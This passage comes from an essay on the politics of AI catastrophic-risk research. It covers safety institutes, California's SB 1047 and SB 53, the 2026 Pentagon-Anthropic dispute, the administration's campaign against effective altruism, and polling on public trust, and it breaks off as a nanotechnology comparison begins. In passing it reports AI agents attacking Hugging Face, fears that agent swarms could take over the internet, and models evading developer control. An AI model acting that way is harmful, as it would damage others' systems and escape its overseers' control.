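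The staff also have to satisfy other scientists. Summerfield and his colleagues at the British institute wrote the paper comparing research on AI scheming to the failed attempts to teach apes language. An office that existed only to promote the field's worries would be unlikely to have published it.

The institutes recruited from the field because most of the people who had designed tests for dangerous capabilities worked at AI companies or at non-profits with effective altruist donors. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Christiano because they thought his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him the following month. His work on training models from human feedback had made him an easy choice on technical grounds.

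Officials were more careful about the field's language. They wrote about "frontier AI" and "dangerous capabilities" and avoided "doom" and "x-risk", terms used on online forums. Some of this was probably tact, since they needed the cooperation of defence ministries and company lawyers. There was also a scientific reason, because testers can find out whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen but can't measure the probability of extinction.

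The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, which made no policy recommendations. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the contents. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

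In that edition, Bengio's team put loss of control in the chapter on malfunctions, next to unreliability and bias, and noted that experts disagreed about how likely it was. A civil servant who thought an AI takeover absurd could therefore still use the rest of the report. But as with the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a quick reader may conclude that loss of control is no more serious than the other malfunctions, when some of the contributors think it could kill everyone.

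### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits if the model caused a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi, former Speaker of the House.

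Some opponents objected that the bill's sponsor had effective altruist funding and that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had co-founded a start-up that sold AI safety tools and might have profited from the new rules. Hendrycks gave up his stake. The conflict of interest was fair to raise, but the legislature still passed the bill comfortably.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and his veto message did not mention effective altruism. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. A supposedly fringe idea thus became part of California law once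 Wiener had removed the provisions that companies most disliked, which suggests that the first bill's burden on companies mattered more than who had thought of it.

### Dropping the word "safety"

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center was still to test models for cyber, biological and chemical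 risks.

In Britain, these changes were less of a defeat for people worried about catastrophe than they first appeared. Ministers explicitly gave up work on bias, one of the main concerns of AI ethics. Researchers who studied catastrophic misuse kept their institute, although it dropped "safety" from its name. The institute also later set up its pooled fund for alignment research, so it had not abandoned loss of control.

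David Sacks, a technology investor and co-host of the podcast *All-In*, was the White House's AI czar for the first year of Donald Trump's second term. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, summarises his programme as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers, and treating China rather than catastrophic risk as the main threat. Sacks attributed resistance to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded network that in his account includes organisations linked to effective altruism and former Biden officials.

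The charge is partly accurate, since Coefficient Giving supplies most of the known charitable money for AI safety. But Sacks's side is also well funded, and he has endorsed an operation worth over $100 million to support Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections and punish candidates who want tougher rules. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a campaign group's investigation from November 2026, found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most disclosed no payment. One post that did disclose payment named a group connected to Marc Andreessen and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. People with a stake in the outcome have funded arguments on both sides, so Sacks's point is a reason to check claims about AI regulation in general.

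### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began attacking effective altruism during a contract dispute with Anthropic. Officials had earlier called AI safeguards they disliked "woke". In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that the department's AI "will not be woke" (Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*). Anthropic was supplying its model, Claude, to the military but, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), did not want it used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

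The department insisted on using the model for every lawful purpose. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would not accept lawfulness as the only limit because American law permits the kind of domestic surveillance he wanted to rule out.

On 27 February Hegseth announced on X that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbid military contractors to do business with it. In the post, which the EA Forum thread *Department of War* reproduces, he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism while seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", according to Tom's Hardware. The top technology official in Hegseth's department called Amodei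 "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The dispute was about contract terms, though Hegseth's description made it sound ideological. Neither of Anthropic's limits had much to do with extinction, and people can oppose mass surveillance without being effective altruists. The Democratic senator Chris Coons defended both limits as "commonsense policies" with broad public support (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). One commenter on the forum thread, who admired Amodei's stand on surveillance, said that the company did not object to autonomous weapons on principle and only thought the technology too unreliable for now.

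On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* quotes her finding that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". MeriTalk notes that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. This distinction is sensible, since a government that dislikes a company's conditions can decline to buy. A related case was still before the appeals court in Washington when the September campaign began.

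### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread began spreading on 8 September. Two days later, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, responded at a defence industry conference in Washington. He had helped lead the department's failed negotiations with Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) quotes him describing a "doom loop" in which people talk themselves into fearing mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, with all those fears gathered "in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could deal with the harms. He also told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

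On 11 September, Sacks and his co-hosts spent much of their podcast presenting the alarm as an organised campaign. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), they suggested it was a "psyop" connected to the elections and to the threat freely available models pose to the large AI companies.

Those companies' leaders then drew more attention to the story. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay asking for slower development. He cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend that a slower pace was worthwhile despite its drawbacks, and said that "American competitive pressure" did not justify recklessness.

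In a series of social media posts on Monday 14 September, Trump answered by dismissing the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity as "a HOAX", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, said that only China was happy about it, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He grouped the warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

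Also on 14 September, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X from the account of Michael's office. Michael told Fox News that the movement and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) reported both remarks the next day in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* and explained to readers what effective altruism was.

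On 16 September, the Washington Examiner reported that Sacks had suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The next day, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

By the following week, a memo about effective altruism was circulating in the White House. Axios obtained the memo and reported that its author was a Trump political adviser outside the White House. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Amodei as one of the people who built its network, and accused its members of putting "shrimp over families". The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly connecting any of them to Amodei. Amodei has said in interviews that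 he is not a member of the movement.

Hegseth used the phrase "sanctimonious rhetoric" when writing about Anthropic's contract, more than six months before the September posts. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the phrase alongside those posts, which makes it look like part of the response to Coxon.

### The administration's reasons

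The administration mainly argued that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, regardless of effective altruists' involvement in AI, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. If advanced AI might escape human control, both losing the race to China and winning it carelessly would be bad outcomes. Altman responded that governments should coordinate internationally, which Trump quickly rejected.

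Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) similarly criticizes the administration for treating American leadership in technology as a matter of national security, which lets it oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. Once someone accepts this reasoning, it is hard to argue for any safety measure that takes time, because the delay seems to help China.

The Defense Department's own reason was that it wanted control of its tools. Elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight, and a general who depends on software has good cause to worry that its maker might withdraw it. But this reason applies to contracts and doesn't help anyone judge Coxon's warning, which was about what AI companies were building.

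Trump also asked why the leaders of any industry would request regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks and his co-hosts had hinted that the big companies would gain from rules that hurt competitors with freely available models. The two suspicions are hard to reconcile, since rules that bankrupted the large companies could hardly be meant to enrich them. A simpler possibility is that some of these executives believe what they say, as Evan Hubinger had insisted his colleagues at Anthropic do.

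### Attacking a label

Forlini reports a less charitable interpretation, that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much wider worry about AI before it leads to legislation. The timing supports this, since the September posts followed warnings from Coxon, Amodei and Altman, and members of both parties in Congress were becoming interested in safety rules. The labels support it too, because in February Trump called Anthropic "woke" and Hegseth accused it of effective altruism, although both were objecting to the same contract terms. The memo also listed unpopular causes that had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

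The administration did not entirely avoid the debate, however, since it made a real argument about China. Effective altruist donors do pay for much of the advocacy that officials complained about. Criticism also came from a Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company, who told Axios that what effective altruists believe "is crazy" and used a ruder word for their views on AI safety. The campaign's critics are probably right about its effect, but the motives behind it may well have been mixed.

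The replies from effective altruists show one way the label shifted discussion from AI risk to effective altruism itself. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, answered the Defense Department's slogan by pointing to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, added that many members, even in AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone, and that much of the movement was keeping quiet. Both were reasonable defences of effective altruism, but they would not tell a reader whether AI agents could take over the internet.

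Basu describes a fear inside the AI companies that warnings about catastrophe will be seen as anti-Trump politics. A researcher who wants to persuade a Republican senator would then have to overcome the senator's party loyalty before discussing any evidence.

### Asking for the models anyway

The same administration had taken some of the danger seriously a few months before. In May 2026, the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed White House officials enough that they considered overseeing leading models before release. They planned a 90-day review, but Trump weakened it after Sacks and industry leaders called three months far too long. The executive order he signed in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing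 System*).

On 12 June the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Trump boasted of such intervention on the day he called the risks a hoax, writing that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. If a president has to stop a company from doing something bad with a model, then the model can do something bad, although someone who thinks AI needs no guardrail except a strong president might see no contradiction between Trump's two claims.

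On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House to sign a safety accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court, and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance said at the event that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

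The accord is much weaker than the rules the field's researchers have asked for, but outside evaluation is one of their oldest proposals. If the companies bring in outside evaluators, they will find many of the experienced ones at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which came out of the community that officials had attacked throughout the month.

That day Trump also signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. He adopted the term as a boast, though it is nearly the same as the title of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that introduced many researchers to the danger.

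### Other governments

Politicians from both main British parties have been friendlier. Labour ministers renamed the institute that Sunak's Conservatives had founded but kept it running. On 30 November 2026 the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His appeal, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. I. J. Good had described that process in 1965, and Yudkowsky's institute spent years working on it when few others would. Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks. He has moved more slowly at home, where he wants international principles before a dedicated AI law.

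On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). These appeals show that heads of government can now discuss loss of control without embarrassment, but they have not yet forced any company to act.

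European law would also have given Anthropic little help in a dispute like the one with the Pentagon. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract.

China is a useful comparison because few people there have reason to care about the field's links to Californian bloggers. Its government signed the Bletchley declaration. In September 2024 its national committee on cybersecurity standards published a framework for AI safety governance, which listed the possibility of AI one day acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. Rationalists had been discussing those dangers for over a decade. The ideas may have reached Beijing partly through the field, since Western safety organisations have brought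 Chinese and foreign scientists together for talks on AI risk, and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, has taken part. Apparently nobody objected to where the ideas came from when Chinese officials included them in the framework. The framework is guidance, however, and China is also racing to build the technology.

### Politics or the connection?

The field's ties to effective altruism were about as strong under Joe Biden as under Trump, but the US government's treatment of the field changed completely. Biden's officials appointed Christiano despite reported protests about his associations. In Britain, similar ties have outlasted a change of governing party. If these ties were the main cause of how governments treat the field, it should have fared about equally badly in all these cases. Party politics and economic interests look like better explanations. Britain gives up less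 by asking for caution than the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies and a stock market that depends on them.

Trump's list of hoaxes includes climate science as well as AI risk. Climate science developed in universities and government laboratories, independently of LessWrong, and is backed by academies and decades of measurements. Its inclusion is further evidence that a more respectable origin would probably not have protected AI researchers from a president who saw their warnings as an obstacle to an economic boom.

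This comparison covers only a few governments, which differ in many other ways, so it can't measure how much each cause contributes. The connection has had effects of its own. It helped researchers get into government in 2023, when the people officials needed already knew one another. In 2026, it gave opponents a target that was easier to put in a slogan than "outside evaluation" would have been.

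It may also have limited Anthropic's private access to the president. When some of Anthropic's staff asked earlier in 2026 whether Amodei could meet Trump, White House officials advised against it. One of them told Axios that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

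## Has the rationalist connection cost the field public trust?

The September 2026 campaign against effective altruism assumed that people would take warnings about AI less seriously once they knew who was giving them. To test that assumption, we need to separate public worry about an AI catastrophe from public trust in the people who study the risk, because a person can have either without the other. Pollsters have often asked about the worry but hardly ever about the researchers. Until 2025 the rationalist connection can't have reduced the general public's trust in the field much, because so few people had heard of effective altruism. The loss of trust may have grown since, and it was probably always greater among officials, editors and professors.

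### How many Americans fear a catastrophe?

The best-known recent figure comes from an online Politico poll by the London firm Public First. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of people were concerned about a threat to human survival. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) had reported in June that only 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. YouGov (2023) had found that 43% were concerned about extinction from AI. YouGov asked a similar question about technology in general for *Technology and Its Effects*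 (2026).

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 43% concerned |
| YouGov, 18 February to 1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% concerned |
| The Argument (Jain), 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
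| Politico, 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How large is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |

Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. It is easier to be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen than to call it likely. Politico's figure drops to 37%, much nearer to Jain's, if we count only the people who called the risk significant or almost certain. A commenter on the EA Forum thread *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out that YouGov's question is ambiguous too, since some people may answer according to how probable they think extinction is and others according to how bad it would be. The Future of Life Institute (2025),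 which organised the 2023 pause letter, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity, but that result depends heavily on the question's condition that companies develop it without proper safeguards.

Fear of extinction also seems to have little effect on how people rank political issues. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name it, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. They may doubt that politicians can do anything about the risk, or they may have given the pollster an answer they hadn't thought about much.

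More people support AI safety measures than fear extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People who support these measures may not have a machine takeover in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

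### Before and after the campaign

Politico's 63% doesn't show that anti-AI sentiment has grown since the administration began attacking effective altruists, though Forlini cites it as a sign of this. Public First conducted the poll from 13 to 15 September, and the Defense Department's slogan about effective altruism and Trump's "hoax" posts both appeared on the 14th. The poll therefore measured opinion while the campaign was starting, and Forlini gives no earlier result for the same question.

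Quinnipiac's polls allow a better comparison because the pollsters asked the same question before and after the campaign. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September the figure was essentially unchanged at 53%. Opinion had soured earlier, with the March figure already 11 points higher than the previous April's. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, Bentley University and Gallup also recorded a rise before the campaign, from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026. These questions were about harm in general, so the results don't rule out a jump in fear of extinction specifically.

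Comparing results from different pollsters can suggest a trend that doesn't exist. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 52% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders reported 67% disapproval among all adults in October. But disapproval in September was already 73% if we exclude the 29% of likely voters who answered "not sure", so the two polls are not good evidence that support collapsed in three weeks.

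Suppose, though, that worry about extinction really did rise after mid-September. It still wouldn't follow that the campaign failed. Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei's essay and the news of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face all reached the public at about the same time, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that headlines about AI catastrophe make people more worried about it. If those events alone would have raised worry by ten points and the campaign took away four, pollsters would find a rise of six, and the campaign would have worked. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

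The campaign may also have been aimed at Republican voters rather than the whole country, and its organisers could have considered it a success if it kept those voters from demanding regulation. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed flat among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%. A campaign a few weeks old can have caused at most part of a gap that opened over three years. In early 2026, YouGov had already found Democrats more worried than Republicans that some technology would end the human race, by 46% to 37%. Even so, 60% of Trump's 2024 voters in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk from AI, and 44% wanted to pause development.

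The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults about AI in June and July, and 1,241 of them had also taken part in its February and March survey. Surveying the same people again could show which of them have changed their minds since September, though not why.

### Whom do people trust on AI?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In a Quinnipiac poll, 24% said they had some or a lot of trust in them, and 74% said not so much or none. Yet in a Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, while 26% considered the warnings marketing. These results are compatible because people often distrust a company but still believe it when it says something against its own interest.

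Americans trust scientists much more. In October 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 76% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 adults whom they trusted to develop AI. About 50% trusted university researchers, roughly the same share as trusted the US military and well above the share that trusted Facebook.

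It's hard to say where AI catastrophic risk researchers fall between those two groups. Some work at companies, some at universities, and many at non-profits that most people have never heard of. No pollster seems to have asked about them as a group. A pollster who did would first have to explain who they are, and the explanation might strongly affect how people answer.

### Who has heard of effective altruism?

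Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, has the best figures on awareness of the movement. It surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. An estimated 12% of adults would say they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% would say the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. The researchers therefore asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it. Between 1% and 2% of adults knew what it was on a lenient reading of the explanations, and fewer than 1% did on a strict reading.

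Longtermism was less familiar than the invented term, at 5%, and Nick Bostrom's name was about as familiar as a fake one. Sam Bankman-Fried was far better known, at 20%, but his fame evidently didn't make the movement he had promoted well known. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, another Rethink Priorities study, put real awareness of effective altruism between 1% and 3% in October 2023, nearly a year after FTX collapsed, and surveys since May 2022 had given similar results. There seems to be no comparable survey about the rationalist community, which is presumably even less well known.

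Among people who knew of effective altruism in 2025, between 65% and 70% viewed it positively and between 20% and 28% negatively. These percentages are rough because they come from only about 55 to 110 people, or 1% to 2% of the 5,600 surveyed. People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower than those who hadn't, by 4.4 to 5.6 on average in the strictly defined group. The scandal may have caused this difference, but people who follow financial news may also differ in other ways.

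The researchers then gave a short description of effective altruism to people who didn't know of it. The description covered evidence, reasoning and cost-effective charities, and ended with AI as an example of a long-term risk. 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. Among Republicans, 50% responded positively, compared with 67% of Democrats. These results are encouraging for the movement, but the description was favorable, and liking a charity movement doesn't necessarily mean trusting its members' forecasts about AI.

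These figures all predate the autumn of 2026, when effective altruism received more attention than ever before. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the New York Post called it a "wacky cult". It also quotes Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who welcomed the scrutiny because "people are curious to learn about us now". In October, Singer, one of the movement's founding influences, cited The Economist as saying that most people who know the movement's tenets support it. That may have been true of the small group who had sought it out, but people who first heard of it from the Defense Department could easily feel differently.

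### What could the connection have cost?

The rationalist connection's effect on public trust depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose trust in the field's researchers, measured from 0 to 100, would average T if nobody knew about their ties to effective altruists and rationalists. If a share p of adults do know, and this lowers their trust by an average of d points, average trust is (1 − p) × T + p × (T − d). This simplifies to T − p × d, so the connection has lowered average trust by p × d points.

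Rethink Priorities' lenient estimate puts p at about 1.5% for early 2025. Nobody has published a value for d, so the table uses an assumed value of 20 points, which would be a large effect.

| Group | Share who know (p) | Where p comes from | Average loss if d is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, early 2025 | 1.5% | Middle of Rethink Priorities' lenient range | 0.3 points |
| US adults, early 2025 | 12% | Everyone who would claim to have heard of effective altruism | 2.4 points |
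| US adults, late 2026 | 30% | Assumed | 6 points |
| Officials and editors who deal with AI | 90% | Assumed | 18 points |

In the first row, the value of d hardly matters because p is only 2%. Even if everyone who knew about effective altruism had lost all trust in AI researchers, the average would have fallen by at most 2 points. In the later rows, d matters a great deal, and a value of 20 could be much too high. Most people who knew of the movement in 2025 liked it, so the connection might have raised some people's trust.

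Awareness of effective altruism is also only a proxy for p. Some people know of the movement but not its role in AI safety, while others may have read that AI researchers belong to a strange Californian sect without learning its name.

### Why the average can mislead

An average over all adults gives everyone equal weight, but the field's standing depends far more on people such as science editors at national newspapers, officials who choose advisers, and professors on hiring committees. These people are much more likely to know about the connection. The published evidence for this is indirect. Rethink Priorities found higher awareness among people with more education and higher incomes, and higher still among those who had attended elite universities. But by 2024 anyone working on AI policy in Washington could have read about the connection in Politico, and the reported protests over Paul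 Christiano's appointment came from government staff rather than voters.

If nine in ten such people know and react as strongly as anyone else, the loss among them is 18 points, sixty times the public's loss in early 2025. Small losses can also have large effects where people compete for a few places. A committee choosing one candidate from two hundred can reject someone over a slight doubt without ever mentioning it.

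The calculation also misses the effect of distrust on press coverage. An editor who distrusts a researcher may decide not to quote them, so readers never hear the warning. A poll would record no loss of trust because those readers never had an opinion of the researcher.

An experiment in medicine suggests that labels affect even experts who can judge the work for themselves. In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The physicians noticed the difference in quality, but they also trusted a trial less when industry had paid for it, however rigorous it was. This was partly reasonable, because drug companies have a record of publishing selectively. A hiring committee could likewise trust research less because effective altruists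 funded it, whether or not that is justified.

### Do scientists lose credibility by speaking out?

Many researchers have worried that advocating policies would damage their credibility, regardless of their associations. Climate scientists have the most experience of this. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,235 American adults each read one of six randomly assigned versions of a post by a fictional climate scientist. The versions ranged from reporting a finding to endorsing a specific policy. Readers found the scientist about equally credible in five of them, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the versions changed trust in climate scientists in general.

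The result suggests that scientists can advocate more freely than they often fear, and that the particular policy matters more than the act of advocating. Later that year, Beall and colleagues, an overlapping team, extended the work to other subjects and found that the controversy around the topic and the proposed solution also matters. A researcher who asks for independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans support, therefore probably risks little. Eliezer Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb data centres is more like advocating nuclear plants, so it probably carries more risk.

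Taking a political side seems to damage trust more. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Floyd Zhang later showed the endorsement to a random half of more than 4,000 Americans. Seeing it greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and somewhat reduced their trust in scientists generally, while Biden supporters hardly changed their views. In a 2024 study, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg gave people profiles of scientists that differed only in the political opinions they had posted on Twitter. People rated the neutral scientists most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more partisan in either direction.

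Given these findings, the September campaign looks more dangerous for the field than the flat polls suggest. When effective altruism was an obscure charity movement, most voters could infer nothing from a researcher's ties to it. If Republicans come to see it as a hostile political faction, a researcher with the same ties could lose a lot of trust among them and perhaps gain a little among Democrats. Averaging the two parties together would hide much of that loss.

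### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures d for AI risk. To measure it, researchers would have to show people the same warning from the same scientist and randomly vary only what they disclose about the scientist's connections. One group would read nothing about them. A second might read that the scientist has a grant from an effective altruist donor, and a third that the scientist belongs to the rationalist community, since people may mind one tie more than the other. Another group should read about a grant from an unrelated foundation, because people might trust any scientist less after being told who funds them.

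The researchers should also ask separately whether people trust the scientist, whether they believe the warning, and whether they support the policy. Like Josh Marshall, people may distrust the messenger without concluding that AI is safe.

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, though it would not be expensive. Assuming individual ratings on a 100-point trust scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the 5% significance level. An experiment with four groups would need fewer people than Politico's poll.

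Recruiting several hundred editors, congressional staff or members of hiring committees would be much harder, though their reactions matter most. They might also guess what the study was about. A neutral sentence about a grant may have less effect than a meme from a government department, so the experimenters would have to test the meme too.

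## What happened when nanotechnology separated from its popular movement?

An experiment could measure how one disclosure changes readers' trust in one scientist, but the only evidence of what happens to a whole field over twenty years is historical. Nanotechnology is the closest precedent that scholars have studied in detail. In the 1980s K. Eric Drexler, an engineer with few ties to the relevant sciences, made the word famous by promising enormous wealth and warning of extinction. By 2005 scientists had turned nanotechnology into a respectable and very well-funded subject and pushed Drexler's followers to its margins.

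### Assemblers and grey goo

K. Eric Drexler studied at MIT in the 1970s, when many of his friends belonged to the L5 Society, which wanted to build colonies in space. He read about genetic engineering and noticed that living cells depend on molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which joins small molecules in a set order to make proteins. In 1977 he began to wonder what people could build if they designed such machines themselves.

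Drexler's 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, described an "assembler", a device that would position molecules precisely enough to build almost anything, including a copy of itself. Drexler expected assemblers to make manufacturing cheap and clean, repair ageing bodies and make space accessible. He also saw that self-copying machines could multiply out of control. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. In the worst case, escaped replicators would consume every living thing for raw material, leaving a mass of replicators that became known as "grey goo".

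Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute that year to prepare society for the technology. Its members were mostly engineers, and they were also interested in artificial intelligence, life extension and space. Few scientists had heard of nanotechnology, and those who had mostly thought it was science fiction. Politicians were more curious, and in 1992 Drexler testified about clean manufacturing at a congressional hearing chaired by Al Gore.

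### Scientists adopt the word

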